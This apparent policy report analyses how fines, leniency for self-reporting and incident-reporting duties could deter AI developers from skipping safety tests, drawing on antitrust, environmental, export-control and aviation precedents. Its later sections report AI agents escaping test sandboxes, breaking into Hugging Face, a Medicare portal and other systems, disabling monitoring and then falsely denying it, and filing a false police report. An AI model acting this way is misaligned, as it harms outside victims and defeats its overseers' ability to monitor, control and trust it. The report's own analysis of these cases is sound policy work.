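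A 50% discount is enough to make a company report only in the bottom row, and only with a long limitation period. The incentive to report also shrinks as that period runs out. With a detection rate of 10% and a five-year limit, a company would be willing to pay up to 29% of the penalty to report on the first day, but up to 9% after four years.

Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a government can reduce the penalty for companies that report themselves without weakening deterrence. It sets the reduced penalty just below the expected penalty for silence. If a silent violator has a 10% chance of paying $500 million, the reduced penalty could be $49 million. Violators report, and anyone considering a violation still expects to lose almost as much as before. The government saves the cost of investigating companies that report, but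 it must keep catching 10% of those that don't, or companies will lose their incentive to report.

The result is less clear-cut when some companies are more likely to get caught than others. A careless developer with a 30% chance of getting caught expects to lose $150 million by staying silent. If it can instead report itself and pay $49 million, a violation that brings in $100 million becomes profitable. An authority that makes every company the same offer has to choose between persuading the companies least likely to get caught to report and deterring violations by those most likely to get caught.

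Robert Innes added in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (1999) that early reports allow early repair. At a detection rate of 10% a year, a violation stays hidden for ten years on average. If a flaw in a model causes $5 million of expected harm each year until someone fixes it, an immediate report prevents about $50 million of harm. The report adds less if the company would otherwise have fixed the flaw quietly, though a quiet repair would not alert other developers with the same flaw.

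### Who would give back the profit?

Authorities often require a company that reports its own violation to give up what it gained from it. Without this condition, a developer could skip a test, earn $50 million from the early release, report the violation and keep the money.

Requiring companies to return their gains also discourages those that broke the rule on purpose from reporting. They broke it because they expected to gain more than they would lose, so they won't return the whole gain to avoid a smaller expected loss. In the study of foreign bribery by Karpoff and colleagues, the average project was worth 3.25% of the company's value, while a 6.4% chance of losing 5.1% of that value is an expected loss of only about 0.3%. Giving up the project's value would therefore cost the average company about ten times as much as staying silent.

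A reduced penalty must be higher than the gain, G, to remove it, and lower than the expected full penalty, p × S, to give the company a reason to report. This is possible only if the full penalty is already large enough to deter the violation. Leniency can therefore supplement adequate penalties but can't replace them.

A reduced fine for self-reporting can still attract companies whose leaders didn't choose the violation, such as those that discover a rogue employee or a misread rule. It can also attract companies that have become more likely to get caught. If an engineer complains to managers about a skipped test and could go to the authorities next, the developer may raise its estimate of the chance of getting caught from 10% to 60%. Reporting the violation then looks attractive even if it only halves the fine. The Justice Department used this incentive in 2024 when it began a whistleblower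 reward program. As Andrews and colleagues explain, a company that received an internal complaint could still qualify for leniency if it reported within 120 days.

Managers may prefer silence even when reporting would save the company money. To qualify for the Justice Department's most lenient treatment, a company has to provide the facts about everyone responsible, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). An executive who approved the violation would therefore give prosecutors evidence against themselves by reporting it. Boards can reduce this problem by letting directors who had no part in the violation decide whether to report it.

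### Why a company might avoid looking

A company has to find a violation before it can report it. Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that strict liability can discourage companies from looking for violations. Internal monitoring deters employees from breaking the rules, but it also produces evidence that the authorities can use against the company.

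Suppose a developer's staff commit ten violations a year, the authorities catch 10% of them, and the company is fined $10 million for each one caught. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If it sets up an internal audit team, violations fall to six, but the team's files raise the chance of detection to 25%. The company now expects to pay $15 million a year, although its conduct has improved. Larger fines make this worse, since at $100 million per violation the audit team would add $50 million to the expected fines instead of $5 million.

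In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman proposed solving this by making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored its staff, reported what it found and cooperated. If a developer that does all three pays $1 million per violation, its six violations cost it $6 million a year, less than the $10 million it would expect to pay without monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman would still charge such a company something, so that it has a reason to prevent the remaining violations.

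AI developers could avoid finding violations by not looking for them. This is a serious concern because most of the evidence comes from their own tests and logs. Their safety frameworks require some testing, so they can't avoid looking altogether, but they can choose how closely to check whether staff followed the framework.

### Has leniency worked?

The best-known success in getting companies to report themselves is in antitrust. The Justice Department started a leniency program for cartels in 1978, but received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and extended protection to executives who cooperated. Applications then rose to more than one a month.

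Nathan Miller tested the effect of leniency in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using two decades of US cartel cases. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should rise at first as existing cartels come to light. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both changes, and estimated that the detection rate rose by roughly 60% and the rate at which new cartels formed fell by about the same percentage. The later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better, and counts of discovered cartels can't fully rule that out.

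Later studies have partly supported him. Steffen Brenner (2009) found that Europe's 1996 leniency program shortened investigations by about a year and a half but showed little sign of deterring cartels. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019) compared 63 countries that adopted leniency laws at different times. Convictions rose and companies' profit margins fell, as expected if cartels were losing control over prices. The fall in margins is stronger evidence of deterrence because margins don't depend on which cartels the authorities discover.

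Leniency programs for cartels rely on distrust between the members. Each company knows that another could confess first and leave it to pay the full fine, so the chance of getting caught rises as soon as one member becomes nervous. A developer that skips a test has no partner that might confess first, and the closest substitute is an employee with a reason to report.

Environmental law is a closer comparison, because a factory can break a pollution rule without anyone else's help. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived most or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, report and promptly correct their own violations. The agency can still collect the money a company saved by breaking the rule.

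In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. The condition predicts this, because recent enforcement raises a company's estimate of p. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that reported went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. Companies that report may simply be more responsible than others, but knowing that would still help a regulator decide whom to inspect.

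In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies mostly used the EPA's self-audit policy to report minor violations, such as missing paperwork, while the agency's inspectors detected more serious ones. A company risks little by reporting a paperwork error, so the number of reports is weak evidence of whether a policy exposes serious misconduct.

The evidence on foreign bribery is weak. In April 2016 the Justice Department began a pilot program that set out, for the first time, what a company could gain by reporting its own violation of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). The department received 30 reports in the next 18 months, up from 18 in the previous 18 months, according to *DOJ Expands and Codifies Policy Incentivizing Corporations to Voluntarily Self-Disclose FCPA Violations*. Mondaq's *Pilot Program No Longer* counts 22 reports in the first year,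 up from 13.

If the underlying reporting rate had not changed, a difference at least as large as that between 18 and 30 reports would arise by chance about one time in nine. Companies may also have reported more because they had become more worried about enforcement. Ropes & Gray's *Evaluating FCPA Pilot Program* (2017) counted 18 resolved FCPA cases in the pilot's first year, compared with seven the year before. The increase in reports is therefore consistent with leniency having a modest effect, but it is poor evidence that leniency alone caused the increase.

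### What the Justice Department offers now

The pilot cut fines by up to 50% for companies that reported but didn't qualify for a declination, and by up to 25% for those that stayed silent but cooperated once caught. The discount for late cooperation weakened the incentive to report. Paying half the fine for certain is cheaper than risking three-quarters of it only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 67%. In 2023 the department raised the maximum discounts to 75% and 50%, which lowered that threshold to 50%.

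In practice the advantage of reporting could be smaller still. The Department of Justice's *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement* explains that the software company SAP didn't report its violations but received a 40% cut for cooperating well. Albemarle, a chemicals company, reported too late to qualify for a declination and received 45%, along with a non-prosecution agreement, which is milder than a deferred prosecution. The commodity trader Trafigura received only 10% because it cooperated slowly and failed to preserve evidence.

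A declination is worth much more than any of these discounts, since the company pays no criminal fine and gives up only its profits from the violation. Andrews and colleagues describe how the Criminal Division at first offered only a presumption that it would decline to prosecute, then made this a guarantee in May 2025. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for all corporate crime except antitrust, which has its own program.

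To qualify, a company has to report voluntarily, cooperate fully, correct the problem and pay what it owes. The department must also not already know about the misconduct (Davis Polk, 2026). There is no fixed deadline, but an official said in 2023 that the department had accepted most reports made within about six months. Albemarle took about nine months to report.

The guarantee doesn't apply in aggravating circumstances, such as very serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm or certain earlier offenses. Prosecutors understandably don't want to promise leniency for the worst crimes, but this leaves companies most uncertain about how they will be treated in the cases the public most needs to hear about.

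A report made only to a regulator or a state government generally doesn't qualify a company for leniency from federal prosecutors, although they can make exceptions for companies that acted in good faith. If a developer's false safety claims amounted to criminal fraud, telling only California about them might not earn the developer leniency.

### How BIS treats silence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), discovering a significant violation and deciding not to report it is also a reason to increase the fine. Previously, such a company only gave up the discount.

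The penalty for silence can make a modest discount much more effective. Suppose a company reports an ordinary violation and pays half the value of the sale. If it stayed silent and got caught, it would normally pay up to the full value, so it would need to expect a 50% chance of getting caught before it preferred to report. If its silence led BIS to treat the case as egregious, the fine could reach twice the value of the sale, and a 25% chance would be enough. The rule gives companies another reason not to look for violations, because it punishes only those that knew about the violation.

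The same 2024 rule made reporting more expensive in large cases. Under the old guidelines, the penalty for a non-egregious violation worth $100 million would have started at no more than $125,000 if the company reported it. It now starts at up to $50 million. BIS considered the old amounts too low to deter violations or encourage companies to invest in compliance. The change is sensible for deterrence, but a company that finds such a violation today has to be much more worried about getting caught before it will report.

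BIS has also made minor errors easier to report. Companies can send a short description, combine a quarter's errors in one report, and normally expect either no action or a warning letter within 60 days.

### Why did Bosch report its sales to Huawei?

In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch became the first to receive a declination from the Justice Department's National Security Division under the new policy. The department had already given one to Balt, a medical technology company, in March, as Segall and colleagues describe.

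Two Bosch subsidiaries sold Huawei $72.4 million of sensors and software without a license. The products came from Germany, but since August 2020 American rules had also covered foreign products for Huawei if they were made with equipment based on certain American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) lists 109 violations from September 2020 to September 2024.

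The violations began with an email on August 25, 2020, in which a compliance employee wrongly told managers at the sensor subsidiary that the new rule didn't affect them. The employee had confused it with a different rule about American parts. One executive relied on the email for years and declined to have staff answer a detailed questionnaire from a compliance colleague in the United States.

Other companies also warned the subsidiary. A contractor wrote in September 2020 that its equipment probably brought the products under the rule. In June 2023 a potential supplier refused to let its chips go to Huawei and pointed to Seagate's $300 million fine. A Bosch compliance employee wrongly replied that this was merely the supplier's internal policy.

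Bosch eventually reported itself to BIS and federal prosecutors while its internal investigation was still under way. The Department of Justice (2026) called the report timely in its declination letter, but neither the letter nor the BIS order gives the report's date. Bosch told BIS that it had stopped the sales as soon as it identified the problem. The last charged sale was on September 26, 2024, so the report probably came in the autumn of 2024 or later.

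The penalty was $36.2 million, exactly half the value of the sales. The Justice Department also required Bosch to give up its $11.4 million profit, but each agency gave credit for payments made to the other, so Bosch paid $36.2 million in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* shows roughly what the bureau could have sought otherwise.

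| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch reports | Up to $36.2 million | Up to $72.4 million |
| Bosch stays silent and gets caught | Up to $72.4 million | Up to about $145 million |

*Starting figures for a civil fine on Bosch's sales under the BIS guidelines.*

Bosch might also have faced criminal charges, though prosecutors would have had to prove that it acted willfully. Bosch says that it made mistakes and didn't break the law on purpose.

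The civil fines alone don't explain why Bosch reported. If it had a 10% chance of getting caught, its expected fine for staying silent would have been $7.2 million in an ordinary case or $14.5 million in an egregious one. Staying silent would also have let the five-year limitation period run out on its earliest sales. Bosch waived that defense in the settlement.

Bosch may have thought its chance of getting caught was far above 10%, because several suppliers had letters on file showing they had warned Bosch. It may also have feared a prosecution or an export ban. Even at a 10% chance of getting caught, reporting would have been cheaper in an ordinary case if those consequences cost more than about $290 million, or 0.3% of Bosch's annual revenue. Or its new compliance staff and lawyers may have insisted on following the law.

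Even with the discount, Bosch paid more than three times what it had earned from the sales. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division's Application* (2026) contrasts the case with the division's 2024 declination for MilliporeSigma, where a rogue employee was responsible and the company apparently made no profit. Prosecutors had not shown in either case that the company's leadership deliberately broke the rules. Both declinations therefore fit the theory that this kind of offer attracts companies that discover a violation more than companies that planned one.

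### How a duty to report differs from a bargain

The AI laws require developers to report certain incidents within hours or days, without offering them anything in return. A developer that doesn't report such an incident commits a further violation.

A fine for failing to report works reasonably well if the incident doesn't reveal any other wrongdoing. Suppose a model deceives its developer despite careful safeguards. In California, the developer faces no penalty for reporting the incident but risks a fine of up to $1 million for staying silent. That risk only has to outweigh the paperwork and any embarrassment of reporting.

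The incentive to report is much weaker if the report would expose a breach. Suppose the model escaped its controls because staff had skipped a promised test, and reporting the escape makes a $1 million penalty for that breach certain. A developer that stays silent risks $2 million in penalties for the skipped test and the missing report. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, it expects to lose $200,000 by staying silent, compared with $1 million by reporting. It would prefer to report only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%, the same threshold as if the state had offered to halve its fine for reporting.

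The duty also covers only incidents, so a developer that skips a test generally has nothing to report if skipping it has no visible consequences. A voluntary program could cover such violations.

None of the three state laws appears to guarantee a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own breach, or to stop the attorney general from using an incident report as evidence. The exemptions from public records laws keep reports from journalists, but not from the officials who enforce the rules. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so a state can require a report and then use it against the company.

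The EU AI Act comes closer to leniency, but mostly for AI other than general-purpose models. When national authorities fine companies under Article 99, they have to consider whether the company reported its own breach. Article 101, which governs the Commission's fines on developers of general-purpose models, doesn't mention self-reporting, though it requires the Commission to consider how serious the breach was and what the developer had committed to under a code of practice. The Commission's assurance that an incident report isn't an admission of wrongdoing helps, but it doesn't prevent facts in the report from being used against the company.

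Other reporting laws give companies more protection. Germany's data protection act requires authorities to get a company's consent before using its data breach notice to fine it. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally bars regulators from acting against a company based on information they learned only from its report. Under both laws, authorities can still act on a violation the company reported if they obtain evidence of it elsewhere.

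### Should AI developers get leniency?

The best argument for leniency is that authorities may have no way to learn about many violations unless companies report them. If a developer reports a skipped test, officials may still be able to have it run while the model is in limited use. A promise of lower penalties would also make it safer for companies to investigate their own conduct.

California, however, has little to offer a developer in return for reporting its own violation. If the state's one-year limitation period runs from the violation, the maximum penalty has an expected cost of about $88,000 at a detection rate of 10%. Lawyers could charge more than that to prepare the report. Waiving the penalty would barely weaken deterrence, but a developer worried about bad publicity would still have little reason to come forward.

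The EU's larger fines leave room for a discount that encourages reporting without making the violation profitable. With a maximum fine of $2 billion and a 10% chance of immediate detection, a large developer that stays silent could pay $200 million on average. If reporting reduced the fine to $100 million, the developer would save money but still pay more than the $50 million it gained from the violation. The Commission would need to publish such a discount in advance, because a developer can't rely on leniency that officials decide on afterward.

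A penalty discount for incident reports that the law already requires is harder to justify. Developers might treat the duty to report as optional, or hold back information until the authorities offered better terms. The EPA's policy avoids this by excluding violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. An AI authority could copy that exclusion but would have to define it narrowly, because frameworks require so much testing that a broad exclusion would leave few violations eligible for the discount.

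An authority that offers leniency also has to decide whether to publish the outcome, as the Justice Department does with declinations (decisions not to prosecute). Publishing means that a violation still does some damage to the company's reputation, but it also makes companies less willing to report, so the authority has to offer a lower penalty to persuade them.

### What could AI borrow from aviation?

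Airlines must notify US investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A crash in December 1974 showed why such a system was needed. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

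The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the reporting system, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes safety warnings. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or people with a recent earlier violation. People have submitted more than two million reports.

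A similar system for AI could collect accounts of models evading their monitoring or of tests that missed a dangerous capability. Developers could learn from each other's near misses without waiting for an annual summary from a state. But removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity when only a few companies build such models. And because people choose what to report, the number of reports wouldn't show whether incidents were becoming more common.

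The aviation waiver also wouldn't help with the running example, since a developer that skips a promised test to release a model sooner does so on purpose. A confidential reporting system could improve safety by revealing honest mistakes, but the authorities would still need to investigate and penalize deliberate violations.

The FAA has a separate program for companies, under which an airline that reports and corrects a violation can avoid a fine. In 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them. An FAA supervisor who was too friendly with the airline allowed this, and it became public only after two FAA inspectors told Congress. Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million. An AI authority that accepted a developer's report would need to check that the developer had since run the test it missed, ideally using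 staff who hadn't negotiated the agreement with the developer.

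## What has happened to AI developers accused of breaking the rules?

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the company's AI agents broke into another company's computers. That was faster than in the bribery and export cases, but the suit relies mainly on laws much older than SB 53. The most specific public accusation under SB 53 came from a nonprofit that compared OpenAI's published promises with its published test results.

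### How did OpenAI find out about the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of agents reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

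OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks, as agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. If that is right, OpenAI had evidence of the problem before Hugging Face did but didn't act on it.

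California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. His office served a subpoena at the end of that month, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on November 16.

California attorney general Rob Bonta had an unusual head start in investigating OpenAI because he had already dealt with the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, says he approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier in return for a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. The state may take longer to act against a developer it knows less well.

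According to the state, OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

California acted much faster against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In November, after a series of traffic violations drew wide attention online, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off freeways immediately (Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). Waymo then withdrew its cars from highways in its other markets. The department could act at once because driverless cars need its permission to operate. AI developers need no such permission to test a model, so Bonta has to persuade a court.

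### Which laws is California using?

The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while deliberately leaving out the protections it builds into its released models.

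A public nuisance is conduct that endangers a whole community or interferes with its rights, such as polluting a river. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

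SB 53 could still be relevant, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but SB 53 makes a developer's policies binding only if they are in its published safety framework.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. The attorney general has four years to bring an unfair competition claim, compared with possibly one year under SB 53. He can also ask the court to make OpenAI give up its profits, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention. He doesn't have to show that the attack was a "critical safety incident", a term that SB 53 defines too narrowly to cover most break-ins that injure nobody.

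### What could the lawsuit cost OpenAI?

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation. That is 1/400 of the maximum under SB 53, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations.

If the court counted each of 80 escapes during testing as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. If it instead counted every person OpenAI misled about its safeguards, and found a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* notes that the state wants the penalty from each defendant it proves responsible, and the complaint names two OpenAI organizations. These totals could therefore double. To match the $50 million gain in the running example, the court would have to find 20,000 violations by one defendant.

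Making OpenAI give up its profits would remove the gain from this violation, but it wouldn't offset the gains from violations that nobody discovers. The amount would also be hard to calculate. The attack happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models, so the state would have to show how much the company earned or saved by testing them unsafely.

The court order that Bonta wants could hurt OpenAI more than the penalties. If a judge barred OpenAI from testing its most capable models until it had a secure environment, the company could lose weeks of progress relative to its competitors. The order would also reduce the risk directly, whereas OpenAI could pay a fine and continue testing as before.

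OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

Other developers have had similar incidents, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis. But an authority with few investigators has to choose a first case, and the first case in an industry tends to affect competitors most. OpenAI's changes since July are a better argument against a broad court order, if the company can show that they work. They don't rebut the allegation that it misled the public before the attack.

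A coalition of attorneys general from other states has also demanded information from OpenAI about the breach and asserted that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed their own suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as the state's suit. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, and they must show they lost money or property because of the conduct. That may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe. But SB 53 leaves penalty suits to the attorney general, so a general law like this one is among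 the few they can sue under.

### Why 80 losses of control are not 80 violations

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published only 19 cases of agents misbehaving as of October 16, most of them from May or June.

The two counts may use different definitions, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI concealed 61 incidents. OpenAI might count an agent that leaves its test environment without touching anyone else's systems as a loss of control, but see no reason to publish it. A single published case might combine several escapes. The published cases may also include agents that OpenAI's staff were using for ordinary work, which wouldn't belong in a count of losses of control during testing.

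Some of the incidents were serious. Stanciuc lists attacks on RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and incidents involving a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's infrastructure, including its store of passwords. OpenAI has told dozens of outside organizations that agents got into their computers, and the state says some of these agents reached employees' personal details, such as home addresses.

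A developer can have a serious incident without committing a violation. For example, it might run every test in its framework, have an agent escape anyway, and report the escape on time. A developer that skips a test it promised to run has violated SB 53 even if nothing goes wrong.

In California's case against OpenAI, Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its testing environment was flawed. The count of 80 escapes supports his argument if many of them came before July and should have prompted the company to act. Escapes that happened or came to light later are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before the attack.

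Incident counts are also a poor way to compare developers. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that barely looks, so a regulator that treated the highest count as the worst record would discourage monitoring. To compare developers fairly, the regulator would need them all to use the same definition of an escape, and would need to know how many tests each ran and how each looked for escapes.

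### Did OpenAI leave out assessments it had promised?

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and the tier would determine the precautions the company had to take.

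The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported in September that OpenAI had released three models since then without publishing any risk tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no section in the reports on these models that corresponded to any of the four categories.

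OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyberattack abilities "critical", the highest level. The company called that policy the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements.

That defense is stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI could argue that rating GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities under the older policy served the same purpose as assigning a tier. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI released Astra after the Hugging Face attack had shown how serious that risk was.

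The tiers are missing from the published reports, and outsiders can't tell why. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally and left them out, which raises the question of whether it had to publish them. If it never assigned them, it appears to have broken its own framework. An investigator could find out which happened by asking for the assessments.

The maximum penalty would again depend on how a court counts violations. It could count one for each of the three model releases, for a maximum of $3 million. It could instead count each of the four missing tiers for each model, for 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. Either amount would be small for OpenAI, but publishing the missing tiers would probably cost it much less.

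A daily penalty would put more pressure on a company to correct an omission quickly. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Under such a rule, leaving a report uncorrected for 90 days could cost a company up to $22.5 million.

In an earlier accusation, in February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI denied that too. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. Law enforcement agencies normally decline to comment, but this makes it hard for other developers to tell whether anyone follows up on such complaints.

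Delay is also a risk for the state. If California's one-year limitation period runs from each violation, the attorney general has until June 2027 to sue over the first of the three releases. Congress could change the law before then. Mills describes a House discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

### How long did other victims go without knowing?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

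California lists attacks on foreign health databases among the attacks that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face attack. The operators of the Medicare portal evidently hadn't noticed the break-in or hadn't recognized what it was. So even when a violation has a victim, authorities may depend on the developer to discover and disclose it.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

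Anthropic called this behavior misaligned and reckless but found no attempt at concealment. If that finding is correct, and nobody was hurt, SB 53 probably didn't require the company to report these incidents. Anthropic published them anyway, which gave outsiders information they would not have received under the law alone. But Anthropic chose what to investigate and publish, so the four cases don't show how often its models behave this way.

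The nonprofits cite press reports of two other incidents involving Claude. In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false report, which ABC News described as a tip about an unsolved murder. In the other, Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of problem in October. Agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News. This comes much closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because a model deceived its developer about its controls. OpenAI would have had to report it to the state only if it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether the company filed one.

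### How has the European Commission started?

The European Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies on September 1, 2026, a month after its enforcement powers took effect. Mills reports that the requests covered safety, security and compliance with copyright rules. Receiving a request doesn't mean a company has been accused of breaking the rules.

The Commission's requests could uncover violations that leave no victim. If officials ask whether a developer ran a particular test before releasing a model, a developer that skipped the test has to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. Refusing or lying would be a further violation with the same maximum fine, which for a large developer could be far more than any SB 53 penalty.

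Questioning developers works only if the questions are specific and officials can check the answers. A developer can answer a general question about its safety practices with a polished description of its policies. The AI Office has limited staff to review replies from more than 30 companies, so it would probably learn more by asking the leading developers for the original test logs of a few models.

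### How the cases came to light

| Case | Who brought it to light | Time to discovery | Response | Law and sanction sought or available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | Days | State investigation about 7 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, lawsuit after about 17 | Unfair competition: $2,500 per violation, lost profits, court order. Public nuisance: court order |
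| OpenAI publishes no risk tiers, June to September 2026 | A nonprofit | Less than two weeks for the latest model, about three months for the first | OpenAI denies a violation; the state does not comment on investigations | SB 53: up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal, June 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | About three months until the government knew | Australia plans tighter AI rules; California's suit cites attacks on foreign health databases | Same as for Hugging Face, in California's suit |
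| OpenAI agents disable monitoring, disclosed October 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | California cites it in its lawsuit | Same as for Hugging Face |
| Claude models enter outside systems, disclosed July to September 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | Nonprofits sued over similar incidents | Unfair competition: court order only |

*Publicly reported cases and allegations. The courts have not yet decided whether any of this conduct broke the law.*

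The delays in the table are short compared with those in bribery and export cases, but SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, so nobody can yet have discovered a violation of it that stayed hidden for longer. If developers had broken the law at a steady rate over those 11 months, the violations discovered so far would have been hidden for just under four months on average, whether the detection rate was 10% or 1% a year. Short delays this early are therefore almost no evidence of how many violations are still hidden.

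The cases also can't show how likely a violation is to lead to a sanction, because nobody knows how many violations go undetected or how the authorities will resolve the ones they know about. It is not yet clear whether the lawsuit against OpenAI has made other developers more careful, because they were already tightening their testing after the summer's incidents.

The break-ins had victims, and the reports that lacked risk tiers were public. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had disabled monitoring. None of the five cases involves a developer that secretly skipped a test, as in the running example. Either developers have run the tests they promised, or they have skipped some without anyone finding out.

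## Which combination of measures would deter an AI developer?

To deter a developer from secretly skipping a safety test, lawmakers most need to set a maximum fine that grows with the developer's size. If regulators can fine a large developer 3% of its turnover, the violation in the running example loses money on average, even when they catch very few such violations. A maximum of $1 million would leave the violation profitable however well regulators inspect.

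Inspectors, informants and longer limitation periods matter most when the developer could gain hundreds of millions of dollars by breaking the rules. Fines of any size work poorly against a violation that could cause a catastrophe, so regulators also need ways to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone.

### How do the measures work together?

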